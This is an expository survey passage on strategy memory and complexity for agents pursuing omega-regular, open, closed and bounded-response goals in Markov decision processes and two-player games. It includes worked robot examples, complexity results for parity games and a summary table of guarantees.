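In 1985, Moshe Vardi applied automata to systems that combine chance with choice. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis developed the approach and in 1995 determined the problem's time complexity. The resulting method builds a deterministic parity automaton for the goal, forms its product with the MDP, finds the parts of the product where the agent can stay and succeed, and maximises the probability of reaching them.

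Luca de Alfaro later called these parts *end components*. An end component is a set of states with at least one chosen action for each. The chosen actions never lead out of the set and can lead from any state in it to any other. An agent in an end component can remain there and visit all of its states infinitely often with probability 1.

Under any policy, the states and actions that occur infinitely often form an end component with probability 1. If the agent takes an action in some state infinitely often, then with probability 1 each possible outcome of that action also occurs infinitely often, so no action in the set leads outside it. The probability of success is therefore the probability of ending in an end component whose largest number is even.

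The algorithm for finding all end components starts with the largest. It divides the states into groups within which every state can reach every other, deletes the actions that might leave their group, then deletes states with no actions left, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. It then checks the largest number in each remaining component. If that number is even, the agent can succeed from anywhere in the component by repeatedly heading for a transition with that number. If it is odd, the algorithm deletes every action that can produce that number and searches what remains for smaller components. The search takes polynomial time. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the same search with the roles reversed to find where a hostile environment can make the agent fail.

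The last step is a reachability problem. Let $W$ be the set of states in the winning components, and let $x_s$ be the highest probability of reaching $W$ from state $s$. These probabilities solve a linear program:

$$\text{minimise } \sum_s x_s \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_s = 1 \text{ for } s \in W, \qquad x_s \ge \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, x_{s'} \text{ for } s \notin W \text{ and every action } a,$$

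with all $x_s \ge 0$. In each state outside $W$, some action makes its inequality an equality, and an optimal policy takes such an action. It has to choose with some care, though. Waiting in place always gives an equality, $x_s = x_s$, and an agent that waits forever never arrives. Among the actions that give equality, the agent should take one that might bring it a step closer to $W$. The result is a memoryless policy on the whole product, which never needs to toss a coin.

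Linear programs have had polynomial-time algorithms since 1979, but the number of arithmetic steps depended on the number of digits in the input. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that in November 2026 OpenAI found an algorithm without this dependence. Writing the probabilities to more decimal places therefore no longer has to increase the number of steps, although each step still handles longer numbers.

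### A worked example

A robot starts on a landing. A hall upstairs has two side rooms, A and B, and the goal is to visit both infinitely often. From the hall, the robot can go left to A or right to B, and from either room it can only return to the hall. These moves always work.

The robot can go up from the landing by the stairs or the lift. The stairs take it to the hall with probability 0.8 and to a cellar it can never leave with probability 0.2. The lift takes it to the hall with probability 0.5, back to the landing with probability 0.4, and to the cellar with probability 0.1.

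The automaton for the goal has two states, "A next" and "B next", and starts in "A next". When it reads the room named in its current state, it switches to the other state by a transition numbered 2. Every other transition is numbered 1 and leaves the state unchanged. The number 2 occurs infinitely often exactly when the robot visits both rooms infinitely often.

The product has ten pairs, of which the robot can reach six:

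| Place | Automaton state | Action in the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | A next | take the lift |
| Cellar | A next | none that helps |
| Hall | A next | go left |
| Room A | B next | return to the hall |
| Hall | B next | go right |
| Room B | A next | return to the hall |

There are two maximal end components. One is the cellar alone, where the only number is 1. The other contains the four pairs upstairs, and it is winning because its largest number is 2. The landing belongs to no end component, because either way up might lead away from it for good.

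That leaves the landing. The value is 1 upstairs and 0 in the cellar, so the linear program asks for the smallest $x$ that satisfies

$$x \ge 0.8 \quad\text{(stairs)}, \qquad x \ge 0.5 + 0.4x \quad\text{(lift)}.$$

The second inequality gives $x \ge 5/6$, or about 0.833. A single lift ride is less likely than the stairs to reach the hall, but the lift is the better choice over repeated rides because a robot that returns to the landing can try again. The value is $5/6$, and the policy in the table attains it.

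### One bit or a coin

The robot needs the automaton state only in the hall, where it goes left in one state and right in the other. One bit of memory is enough, and a deterministic policy needs that bit. Without it, the robot would always leave the hall by the same side, so it would keep returning to one room and never visit the other.

A robot without memory can instead choose a side by tossing a coin each time it is in the hall. It fails only if from some point on it always chooses the same side. This has probability 0, so once the robot is in the hall it succeeds with probability 1. Starting from the landing, it therefore attains the value of $5/6$ by taking the lift. The coin needn't be fair, as long as both outcomes have positive probability.

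But the coin does not guarantee success, because a history in which the robot goes left every time is still possible, even though it has probability 0. Once upstairs, the alternating robot has only one possible history, which succeeds. In a game without chance, only the alternating robot's policy would count as winning.

The two robots also differ in how long they can go between visits to a room. The alternating robot returns to B every four steps. The coin-tossing robot has a $1/1024$ chance of going left ten times in a row from any given moment, and in an endless run, runs of ten lefts, and even of a thousand, will occur infinitely often with probability 1. If the goal also required a visit to B at least every twenty steps, the coin-tossing robot would fail with probability 1, while the alternating robot would still be certain to succeed once it reached the hall.

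Random choices also cannot replace memory for every omega-regular goal. For example, they did not help the robot that had to visit B and then settle in A. Work on exactly how much memory each goal needs came later, mostly after 2005.

### How large the automaton can get

Both the memory bound and the running time depend on the size of the deterministic automaton. For an LTL formula of length $n$, the standard translation gives a nondeterministic automaton with up to exponentially many states. Making it deterministic can cause a second exponential increase, to around $2^{2^n}$ states.

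Some short formulas do require automata of roughly this size. Imagine a robot doorkeeper that reads a list of visitors' codes, each consisting of a start signal and $n$ binary digits. Then a bell rings once, one more code follows, and the robot must open the door if and only if that code was on the list. The condition "the last code was on the list" is the LTL formula

$$\mathrm{F}\Big(\text{start} \wedge \bigwedge_{i=1}^{n} \big(\mathrm{X}^i\, 1 \leftrightarrow \mathrm{F}(\text{bell} \wedge \mathrm{X}^i\, 1)\big)\Big),$$

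where $\mathrm{X}^i\,1$ means that the digit $i$ steps later is 1. The formula compares some code on the list with the last code, digit by digit, and its length grows only as $n^2$.

By the time the bell rings, a deterministic automaton must have recorded which codes have occurred. There are $2^n$ codes of $n$ binary digits, so there are $2^{2^n}$ possible sets of codes. Three-digit codes give 256 sets, and ten-digit codes give $2^{1024}$, a number with 309 decimal digits.

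In this case the policy needs just as much memory as the automaton. Suppose the codes arrive at random, so that every list has positive probability. A robot with enough memory always opens the door correctly. Now suppose a robot is in the same memory state after two lists with different sets of codes. Some last code was on only one of the lists, but the robot treats it the same way in both cases, so it errs with positive probability. An optimal policy therefore needs a separate memory state for each set, and the memory this requires, though finite, can be more than any physical device could hold.

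Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved that the time is also unavoidable in general. Deciding whether some policy in an MDP achieves an LTL goal with probability 1 is complete for doubly exponential time, so every algorithm takes doubly exponential time on some inputs. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner had proved the same in 1989 for LTL goals against an opponent. The exponentials come from the formula, and for a fixed formula, planning takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Many everyday requirements also have automata with few states, as in the hall example.

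### The complexity of parity games

Once the automaton is built, the rest takes polynomial time for an MDP. If there is an opponent, the remaining task is to solve a parity game, which means finding out who wins and with what strategy. For decades nobody knew whether a polynomial-time algorithm for this existed.

The memoryless theorem at least makes solutions easy to check. Once the agent commits to a memoryless policy, only the opponent has choices left, and it is quick to test whether the opponent can reach a loop whose largest number is odd. The same test works for a policy of the opponent. The problem is therefore in both NP, where "yes" answers have short proofs, and coNP, where "no" answers do. Marcin Jurdziński showed in 1998 that it is also in UP and coUP, where the short proof is unique (cited in Lehtinen, Parys and colleagues, 2022). Problems in these classes are often expected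 to have fast algorithms, but those known for parity games took exponential or slightly less than exponential time.

In 2017 Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan found a *quasi-polynomial* algorithm, a result that *Favorite Theorems* (2024) calls surprising. It takes time $n^{O(\log d)}$ for $n$ positions and $d$ different numbers, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. When $n = 1024$, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is $2^{100}$, while $2^n$ is $2^{1024}$. Several other quasi-polynomial algorithms followed.

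In November 2025, *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) announced a polynomial-time algorithm. Almost a year later, *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) still described the existence of such an algorithm as a longstanding open problem.

A polynomial-time solution then came by way of *mean-payoff games*, in which each move carries a reward and the agent tries to make the long-run average reward as high as possible. A well-known translation turns parity games into mean-payoff games. In a parity game with $n$ positions, give each position numbered $i$ the reward $(-n)^i$. Even numbers then earn positive rewards and odd numbers negative ones, and larger numbers outweigh smaller ones. Consider a loop that passes through each position at most once and whose largest number $p$ is even and positive. One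 position contributes $n^p$, and at most $n - 1$ others contribute $-n^{p-1}$ or more, so the total is at least

$$n^p - (n-1)\,n^{p-1} = n^{p-1} > 0.$$

If the largest number is 0, every reward in the loop is 1 and the total is again positive. If the largest number is odd, the total is negative by the same reasoning. A memoryless policy that wins the parity game allows only loops whose largest number is even, so it guarantees a positive average. The agent therefore wins the parity game exactly when the mean-payoff game has a positive value.

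The rewards in this translation can have up to about $d \log n$ digits. Older algorithms for mean-payoff games took time proportional to the magnitude of the rewards rather than to their number of digits, so they took exponential time on these games.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, November 2026) removed the obstacle. It solves games with $k$ random positions in $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, where $N$ measures the size of the graph. The bound doesn't depend on the rewards. When $k = 0$ it is polynomial, so parity games can be solved in polynomial time using the translation above. The algorithm also returns an optimal memoryless policy for each player, and these policies solve the parity game as well.

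Lu and colleagues begin with discounted games, in which later rewards count for less. Their algorithm keeps one policy for each player and computes what each policy guarantees, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the value of every position. Each round improves the policies and at least halves the largest gap between the bounds. The possible nonzero gaps fall into polynomially many ranges, each of which takes polynomially many halvings to cross, so the gap reaches zero after polynomially many rounds. The algorithm picks a discount so slight that the optimal policies are also optimal for the long-run average. One step uses a construction from an OpenAI preprint.

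The result is more general than parity games require. According to *The Number of Tropical Order Types and Coherent Matching Fields* (2026), nobody knows a polynomial-time translation in the other direction, from mean-payoff games to parity games.

The bound of Lu and colleagues is no longer polynomial if the graph has arbitrarily many random positions. *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, October 2026) gave a quasi-polynomial algorithm for such games, which also applies to parity games with chance. OpenAI published quasi-polynomial algorithms at about the same time. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information among the results of late November. That algorithm would cover parity games with chance too, but Lu and colleagues, writing in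 the same month, cite only a quasi-polynomial bound for the general case.

A polynomial algorithm for parity games does not make LTL planning against an opponent polynomial, because the algorithm has to solve the product game. For the doorkeeper's ten-digit codes, that game has more than $10^{308}$ positions.

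## From 1985: open and closed goals that no finite automaton recognises

The finite-memory theorem for omega-regular goals relies on running the goal's automaton alongside the environment, so it doesn't apply to the many goals that no finite automaton recognises. These include some open and closed goals, which are at the lowest level of the Borel hierarchy. For these open and closed goals, one can instead ask how soon success or failure becomes certain.

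Leslie Lamport made a similar distinction between requirements for computer programs in 1977. Under a *safety* requirement, something bad must never happen, such as two processes entering a critical section at once. Under a *liveness* requirement, something good must eventually happen, such as the program finishing. Alpern and Schneider (1985) made both ideas precise in *Defining Liveness*. In their definition, every violation of a safety requirement happens at an identifiable step, and nothing later can repair it. The safety requirements are exactly the closed goals in a topology that they credit to Gordon Plotkin. A liveness requirement is one that every finite history can be extended to meet, and these requirements are the *dense* sets.

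Neither openness nor liveness implies the other, since "reach B within ten steps" is open but not live and "visit B infinitely often" is live but not open. Liveness is also a poor guide to how hard a goal is. Alpern and Schneider show that any goal becomes dense, and therefore live, if one adds to it all the histories that end with one fixed state repeated forever. If that state is "heads" in an endless series of fair coin tosses, the added histories have probability 0, so the agent's task is exactly as hard as before.

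The definition of safety puts no limit on how complicated the bad thing can be. One of their examples is serving requests in the order they arrive. Suppose two customers keep sending orders to a clerk faster than the clerk can fill them. To detect an order filled too early, an observer has to remember the whole queue, which can grow without limit, so no finite automaton recognises this closed goal. A clerk who never fills an order meets the goal without any memory, because the goal doesn't require any order to be filled. If the clerk must also fill an order at every second step, the goal is still closed, but the clerk has to remember the queue too.

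Call two finite histories equivalent if the same continuations lead to success after both. Colcombet, Fijalkow and Horn (2022), in *Playing Safe, Ten Years Later*, recall that a closed goal is omega-regular, and so recognised by a finite automaton, exactly when its finite histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The same holds for open goals, because a goal and its complement have the same classes.

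### A random walk that gets ahead to the left

The random walk of Aminof and colleagues has an open goal that fails this test. Each step goes left with probability $p$ and otherwise right, and the walk succeeds if at some point it has taken more left steps than right steps.

Suppose a deterministic automaton with $m$ states recognised this goal, and let it read $m$ steps to the right. It must be in the same state after $i$ steps as after $j$ steps, for some $i < j$. Let the walk then take $i+1$ steps to the left and go right forever. This continuation achieves the goal after $i$ steps to the right but not after $j$, because in the second case the steps to the left never outnumber those to the right. But the automaton is in the same state in both cases, so it accepts both histories or rejects both. This is called a *pumping argument*, because it uses a loop in the automaton to add steps to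 a history without changing whether the automaton accepts it.

The probability of success has a simple formula. Call it $x$. If the first step goes left, the walk has succeeded. If it goes right, the walk must make up one step and then gain another, and it does each with probability $x$. So

$$x = p + (1-p)\,x^2,$$

which has the solutions $1$ and $p/(1-p)$. If $p \ge 1/2$, the second solution is at least 1, so $x = 1$.

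If $p < 1/2$, then $x$ is the smaller solution, $p/(1-p)$. Let $x_n$ be the probability of success within $n$ steps. Then $x_0 = 0$ and $x_{n+1} \le p + (1-p)x_n^2$. If $x_n$ is at most $p/(1-p)$, the right-hand side is too. By induction, every $x_n$ is at most $p/(1-p)$, and so is their limit $x$. A walk that goes left a third of the time therefore gets ahead with probability $1/2$, and one that goes left 40 percent of the time gets ahead with probability $2/3$.

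Choosing between two such walks without knowing their probabilities is a different problem, which came up from 2022 on.

### Open goals: finite memory gets close to the value

The random walk allows only one policy, which is therefore memoryless and optimal, but some open goals have no finite-memory optimal policy. Still, for every open goal in a finite MDP with known probabilities and every positive ε, there is a finite-memory ε-optimal policy.

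To prove it, let $G$ be the goal and $v$ its value. For each $n$, let $G_n$ be the bounded-horizon goal "success is certain by step $n$". These goals grow with $n$, and their union is $G$, because every success at an open goal becomes certain at some step. Pick any policy that achieves $G$ with probability at least $v - \varepsilon/2$. As $n$ grows, its probability of achieving $G_n$ tends to its probability of achieving $G$, so for some $n$ it achieves $G_n$ with probability at least $v - \varepsilon$. The agent can therefore play for $G_n$ instead. It can find the best policy for $G_n$ by working backwards from step $n$, and this policy is a finite table because there are only finitely many histories of up to $n$ steps. After step $n$, the agent may do anything.

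If $v_n$ is the value of $G_n$, the proof also shows that $v_n$ rises to $v$. A planner that can recognise when success is certain can therefore compute better and better lower bounds on the value by extending the deadline. The proof gives no deadline that guarantees a given accuracy, so the planner can't tell from these bounds alone how close they are to $v$.

The table can be enormous, but the agent often needs far less memory. *Strategy complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision processes and simple stochastic games* (Chatterjee and Ibsen-Jensen, 2012) studies an agent that has to reach a target state by a deadline. In an MDP with $n$ states, a policy that only counts steps can be ε-optimal with memory of size at most $\log\log(1/\varepsilon) + n + 1$, and in general the size can't be much smaller. This bound doesn't depend on the deadline because, when the deadline is very far away,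 the agent can play as if there were none and will still almost certainly reach the target in time if it reaches it at all.

### Waiting for one more coin

Sometimes the best any policy can do is come within ε of the value. Suppose an agent can wait for as long as it likes, and once it stops waiting, it tosses a fair coin at every step. An agent that waited $n$ steps succeeds if at least one of its first $n$ tosses is a head. This goal is open, because a head within those $n$ tosses guarantees success whatever happens later. It isn't omega-regular, because an automaton would have to store the number of steps the agent waited.

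An agent that waits $n$ steps before tossing succeeds with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, so the value is 1, but no policy attains it. If the agent has a positive probability of starting to toss after some number of steps $n$, it can fail by seeing $n$ tails in a row, and if it never starts, it certainly fails. The robot that had to return from room B as fast as it got there had the same difficulty.

Finite memory does well here. With 21 memory states, the agent can count to 20 and fail less than once in a million attempts. It can even do without memory if it randomizes. Suppose that at each step it starts tossing with probability $\delta$ and otherwise goes on waiting. It then waits exactly $n$ steps with probability $\delta(1-\delta)^n$, so its probability of failure is

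$$\sum_{n \ge 0} \delta(1-\delta)^n\, 2^{-n} = \frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, this memoryless agent succeeds with probability about 0.98, and a small enough $\delta$ brings that probability as close to 1 as desired.

One can move the counting from the goal into the environment by replacing the series of tosses with a single toss of a biased coin, which comes up heads with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$ after $n$ steps of waiting. The goal is now "reach heads", which has a two-state automaton, but there is still no optimal policy. The environment is no longer an MDP, because its probabilities depend on the whole history. Aminof and colleagues point to an environment of this type, with a fixed list of possible transitions, as a case where even a reachability goal has no optimal policy. The theorem that omega-regular goals have finite-memory optimal policies therefore requires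 a simple environment as well as a simple goal.

### Stopping a fair random walk

An open goal may also have an optimal policy, but none with finite memory. In one example, a random walk goes left or right with probability 1/2 each, and at every step the agent either lets it continue or stops it. The agent succeeds if, when it first stops the walk, the numbers of left and right steps are equal and greater than zero.

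An agent that can count succeeds with probability 1. It tracks the difference between the number of steps left and the number of steps right, and stops the walk the first time this difference returns to zero. With probability 1, a fair walk started at any point later reaches the position one step to the left, and by symmetry the position one step to the right. The walk therefore returns to zero with probability 1 whichever way the first step goes.

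An agent with finite memory can do this until the difference gets too large. Suppose it tracks differences below $N$ and gives up at $N$. After the first step, the difference is 1. The walk is fair, so the expected difference is still 1 when the walk first hits 0 or $N$. If $q$ is the probability that it hits $N$ first, then $qN = 1$, so the agent succeeds with probability $1 - q = 1 - 1/N$. It needs about $2N$ memory states because it must also remember which direction is ahead.

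With about 200 memory states, the agent thus succeeds 99 percent of the time. The general proof for open goals would give it a much larger memory. A fair walk takes about 6,400 steps to return to its start with probability 0.99, and a table of all histories of that length would have more than $10^{1900}$ entries.

No finite-memory policy succeeds with probability exactly 1. Suppose a policy with $m$ memory states did. It could never stop the walk after a series of left steps alone, since every such series has positive probability and stopping there is a failure. Among the first $m+1$ such series, two of different lengths, $i$ and $j$, can leave the agent in the same memory state. Since the policy succeeds with probability 1, some continuation after $i$ left steps has positive probability and ends with the agent stopping at a difference of zero. After $j$ left steps, the agent follows the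 same continuation and stops with the same probability, but the difference is now $j - i$. The policy therefore fails with positive probability, which is a contradiction. The argument also covers randomized policies, because it only uses what can happen with positive probability.

### Closed goals: some policy is always optimal

Unlike an open goal, a closed goal always has an optimal policy in a finite MDP with known probabilities, though that policy may need infinite memory.

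The agent *survives* to step $n$ if its failure isn't yet certain at that step. It achieves a closed goal exactly when it survives to every step. For each $n$, let $\pi_n$ be the best deterministic policy for surviving to step $n$, again found by working backwards, and let $u_n$ be its probability of doing so. Since achieving the goal requires surviving to step $n$, no policy achieves the goal with probability above $u_n$, so $u_n$ is at least the value $v$.

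These policies can be combined into one. There are finitely many possible first actions, so infinitely many of the policies $\pi_n$ choose the same one. Among these, infinitely many also act the same way after every one-step history, because there are finitely many ways to act after those histories. Repeating this for histories of every length produces a policy $\pi$ that, up to any given step $m$, agrees with infinitely many of the $\pi_n$.

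Take one of these policies with $n \ge m$. It survives to step $n$ with probability $u_n$, so it survives to the earlier step $m$ with at least that probability. Since $\pi$ acts identically up to step $m$,

$$P_\pi(\text{survive to step } m) \;\ge\; u_n \;\ge\; v.$$

This holds for every $m$. The probability that $\pi$ survives forever is the limit of these probabilities as $m$ grows, so it is also at least $v$, and $\pi$ is optimal.

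In topological terms, the proof uses two facts. The space of policies is *compact*, meaning here that every sequence of policies has a subsequence that converges to some policy. The probability of achieving a closed goal is *upper semicontinuous*, meaning that it can't drop in the limit. The probability of achieving an open goal can drop, as it does when the policies "wait $n$ steps, then toss" converge to "wait forever". Their success probabilities converge to 1, but "wait forever" succeeds with probability 0.

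Compactness depends on having finitely many actions. If an agent can choose any positive integer $n$ and then survives with probability $1 - 1/n$, no choice is optimal, even though a single step decides the outcome. For more general decision problems, Schäl (1975), in *On dynamic programming*, gave two sets of conditions under which the policies form a compact space, by studying the probability distributions that policies produce on histories. Balder (1989), in *On compactness of the space of policies in stochastic dynamic programming*, replaced both sets with a single weaker one, which also makes expected rewards upper semicontinuous.

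The distinction between open and closed goals corresponds to an older one between rewards and costs. If we treat every finite history as a separate state, an open goal amounts to a reward of 1 when success becomes certain, and a closed goal to a cost of 1 when failure becomes certain. The resulting problem has countably many states and finitely many actions. *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Critera, I* treats such problems for arbitrary utility functions on the sequence of states, and develops analogues of the classical theories of positive and negative rewards. A memoryless policy for the enlarged problem may still require infinite memory in the original MDP, because each state of the enlarged problem is a whole history.

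### One fixed sequence

An optimal policy for a closed goal may need infinite memory, as the goal "move at exactly the square-numbered steps" showed. An agent whose memory is too small for the optimal policy can still come close to optimal on an open goal, but on a closed goal its probability of success may be zero.

Suppose the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 at each step, and the goal is to produce one fixed sequence that never settles into a repeating pattern, such as the binary digits of $\sqrt{2}$. This goal is closed, since the agent fails at the first wrong digit. A policy that looks up each digit attains the value, which is 1. A deterministic agent with finite memory fails because it eventually returns to an earlier memory state and repeats its outputs from then on.

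A randomized agent with finite memory also fails with probability 1. Suppose it produced the whole sequence with probability $c > 0$. The probability of producing the first $n$ digits correctly falls towards $c$ as $n$ grows, so once the agent has got enough digits right, it gets all the rest right with probability close to 1. From some step on, there is therefore always a memory state from which the agent produces the rest of the sequence with probability above 1/2. Since there are only finitely many memory states, the same state must have this property at two different steps $i$ and $j$. But two different sequences can't both have probability above 1/2 from the same memory state, so the rest of the sequence is the same after step $i$ as after step $j$. The sequence therefore eventually repeats, contrary to the assumption.

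A program with enough storage can still carry out the optimal policy for the digits of $\sqrt{2}$. *Finite-memory strategies in two-player infinite games* (Bouyer, Le Roux and Thomasset, 2021) instead uses a sequence that no program can compute, so a winning policy exists but none is computable.

A goal can combine this difficulty with that of the waiting agent. Suppose the agent must output the digits of $\sqrt{2}$ and also wait and toss coins as before. The value is still 1, but no policy attains it, and every finite-memory policy scores 0. The combined goal is neither open nor closed, but it is the intersection of an open goal and a closed one, so even a goal of such low complexity can lack both guarantees.

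### Plans and opponents without chance

Several of these difficulties come from chance. In deterministic planning, where the agent knows exactly what each action will do, a deterministic policy produces a single history. If any possible history meets the goal, the agent can follow it, so the value is always attained. An open goal takes only a finite list of actions, because the agent can stop following the history once success is certain. For a closed goal, the agent may have to follow the history forever, which can require infinite memory, as in the example of the digits of $\sqrt{2}$.

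An opponent doesn't change this for open goals. On a finite game graph, an agent that can win an open goal can win it within a fixed number of steps. Bouyer and colleagues prove this for games in which the players move simultaneously, and the result also holds when they take turns. The histories that can occur under a winning policy before success is certain form a tree. Since the policy always wins, the tree has no infinite branch. Each history has only finitely many one-step continuations, and by Kőnig's lemma, a finitely branching tree with no infinite branch is finite. Its longest branch gives the time limit, and the agent can store the whole tree in finite memory.

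This argument fails when the steps are random. When the agent stops a fair random walk, its optimal policy allows one history in which the walk goes left forever. That history has probability 0, so it doesn't lower the agent's score, but it is an infinite branch of the tree, so there is no time limit. If an opponent chose the steps, it would send the walk left every time, and the agent would lose. With random steps the agent can succeed with probability 1, but doing so may take more memory than any finite machine has.

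A closed goal may need infinite memory even without an opponent, and so also with one. But some closed goals with infinitely many classes of equivalent histories don't need infinite memory. Suppose a robot's moves charge or drain its battery by one unit, and the goal is never to let the charge fall below zero. An automaton would have to track the exact charge, which has no upper limit, so the goal isn't omega-regular. Colcombet and colleagues explain that an agent that can win such an *energy game* still needs no memory.

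The reason is that extra charge never makes a safe move unsafe. Each position from which the robot can survive has a minimum charge that is enough. The robot always makes a move that would be safe with exactly that charge. If it has more, the move is still safe and leaves it with at least the minimum for the next position. So the robot can choose its moves without knowing its charge.

This works because the robot is certain to survive. In an MDP, where it may only be able to maximise its probability of survival, the best move can depend on the charge. Suppose one exit drains five units and then leads to safety, while another uses no charge but leads to safety only half the time. The robot should take the first exit if it has at least five units, and the second otherwise.

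Bouyer and colleagues generalise the idea behind energy games. They show that an agent that can win a closed goal can win it with finite memory if, in every infinite sequence of histories from which it can still win, some later history allows all the successful continuations that an earlier one does. The agent follows a winning policy until the current history is at least as favourable as an earlier one, then continues as if it were back at the earlier one. By Kőnig's lemma, this always happens within a fixed number of steps, so a finite table is enough. The condition holds for a robot that must keep several batteries above zero. It fails for the digits of $\sqrt{2}$, because each correct beginning has exactly one successful continuation and no two of these are the same. In 1997, Stefan Dziembowski, Marcin Jurdziński and Igor Walukiewicz determined how much memory a goal needs in the worst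 case over all game graphs, for goals that depend only on what happens infinitely often.

### Answers within some bounded time

Some goals that no finite automaton recognises come up naturally in engineering. The LTL formula G (request implies F answer) allows the waiting time to grow without bound, with ten steps for the tenth request and a million for the millionth. A designer would usually want to rule this out, but may not know in advance which time limit is achievable. *Stochastic Games with Finitary Objectives* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Horn, 2009) studies goals that require a limit without fixing its value. From some point on, every request must get an answer within $b$ steps, where $b$ can be any number but may not grow during the run.

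For a fixed $b$ and starting point, this is a closed goal, because any violation becomes certain after $b$ steps. The *bounded-response goal* is the union of these closed goals over all $b$ and all starting points, so it is in $\Sigma^0_2$, the same level as "from some point on, stay in A forever".

The bounded-response goal isn't omega-regular, though. If it were, removing its histories from those that satisfy the LTL formula would leave another omega-regular goal, consisting of the histories in which every request gets an answer but the delays grow without limit. Every nonempty omega-regular goal contains a history that eventually repeats, because its automaton can follow the same accepting loop forever. But a history that eventually repeats also repeats the same delays, so they can't grow without limit. The test with equivalent histories doesn't detect this, because the bounded-response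 goal doesn't depend on any finite beginning, which makes all finite histories equivalent. The test is reliable only for open and closed goals.

The parity version of the goal treats each odd number as a request and any larger even number as an answer. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that on finite game graphs, with or without chance, the agent has a memoryless optimal policy for this goal, but the opponent may need infinite memory. In their example, the opponent can delay each answer for as long as it likes. If it delays one answer forever, no further requests arrive, and a single unanswered request doesn't violate the goal. So the opponent delays the first answer by one step, the second by two, and so on, which requires it to count without limit. With finite memory, the opponent would eventually repeat itself against a memoryless agent, and the delays would stay bounded.

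Memory is also bounded for an agent that faces $d$ kinds of request, each with its own kind of answer. The ordinary goal requires answers of a kind to keep coming forever if requests of that kind do, which takes up to $d!$ memory states. With bounded response, $d \cdot 2^d$ states are enough. For ten kinds of request, these limits are 3,628,800 and 10,240 states, so the stricter goal can take much less memory.

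The choice between the two goals also affects which policy is best in an MDP. Suppose a robot can answer each request in two ways. One always takes three steps. The other succeeds with probability 1/2 at each step, so it takes two steps on average. Both satisfy the LTL formula with probability 1. But over infinitely many requests, the random method will exceed every time limit with probability 1, like the coin-tossing robot in the hall, so only the three-step method bounds the response time.

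The same holds in general. The agent can succeed only by reaching a state from which it can keep the delays bounded whatever the outcomes are. An optimal policy therefore maximises the probability of reaching such a state and then keeps the delays bounded. In the parity version, both parts are memoryless. The states from which the agent wins with probability 1 can be found in time polynomial in the size of the graph, even against an opponent. In 2009, nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm for the same task with ordinary parity goals.

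The guarantees depend on the class of goals and the setting. The table covers turn-based games on finite graphs, without randomness. The entries in the last column apply when the agent can win.

| Goal | Deterministic planning, if some history succeeds | Finite MDP with known probabilities | Two-player game on a finite graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded-horizon | finite memory is enough | a finite-memory policy is optimal | finite memory is enough |
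| Open | finite memory is enough | there may be no optimal policy, or none with finite memory, but finite-memory policies come arbitrarily close to the value | finite memory is enough, and the agent wins within a fixed time |
| Closed | may need infinite memory | some policy is optimal, but every finite-memory policy may score 0 even if the value is 1 | may need infinite memory |
| Omega-regular | finite memory is enough | a finite-memory policy is optimal | finite memory is enough |
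| Bounded-response | finite memory is enough | a finite-memory policy is optimal | finite memory is enough for the agent, but in games the opponent can win, it may need infinite memory |
| Borel in general | may need infinite memory | there may be no optimal policy, and every finite-memory policy may score 0 even if the value is 1 | may need infinite memory |

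## 2005 to 2025: finding every goal that finite memory can serve

Finite memory is enough for every omega-regular goal and for some goals that no finite automaton recognises. For example, a robot that has to keep its battery from running out needs no memory, although its goal isn't omega-regular. Between 2005 and 2023, researchers worked out that a goal must be omega-regular if finite memory is enough for both the agent and the opponent on infinite game graphs as well as finite ones.

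In this work, every move on a game graph has a label, such as the name of a room, and a goal is a set of infinite label sequences. The same goal therefore applies to any graph that uses those labels.

### Goals that need no memory on finite graphs

In 2005 Hugo Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka characterised the goals for which both players have optimal memoryless policies on every finite game graph. These are the goals that have two properties, monotony and selectivity, and whose complements have them too.

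Suppose an agent can choose between two sets of continuations, and after some beginning of a history only the first set lets it succeed. Monotony requires that there is no other beginning after which only the second set does. The goal "the first two rooms are the same" violates monotony, because the second room has to be A if the first was A, and B if the first was B.

Selectivity requires that if an agent can succeed by mixing two kinds of loop through a position, it can also succeed by using only one kind, or by leaving the position without taking either. The goal "visit both A and B infinitely often" is not selective, because the agent has to mix loops through A with loops through B.

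The proof uses induction on the number of choices in the graph. Suppose the agent has two moves at some position. Deleting either move gives a smaller game, in which both players have optimal memoryless policies by induction. In the full game, the opponent can remember which move the agent took last and follow its own optimal policy for the smaller game that keeps that move. The history then consists of stretches from the two smaller games, and the two properties imply that the agent gains nothing by mixing them. So the better of the agent's two memoryless policies is still optimal. The same argument applied to the opponent's choices gives the opponent an optimal memoryless policy too.

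Both properties depend only on what a single player can achieve, so to prove that neither player needs memory, it is enough to check the finite graphs on which one player makes all the choices. This makes some proofs very short. For example, the *mean-payoff* goal is to achieve a long-run average reward of at least 0. An agent that makes every choice in a finite graph should go to the loop with the highest average and stay on it. If that loop passes through a position twice, it splits into two shorter loops, and at least one of them has an average at least as high. The best loop therefore needs to visit each position only once, and the agent can follow it without memory. The same reasoning works for the opponent, so neither player needs memory when they play against each other. Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski had proved this directly in 1979.

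### One memory for all finite graphs

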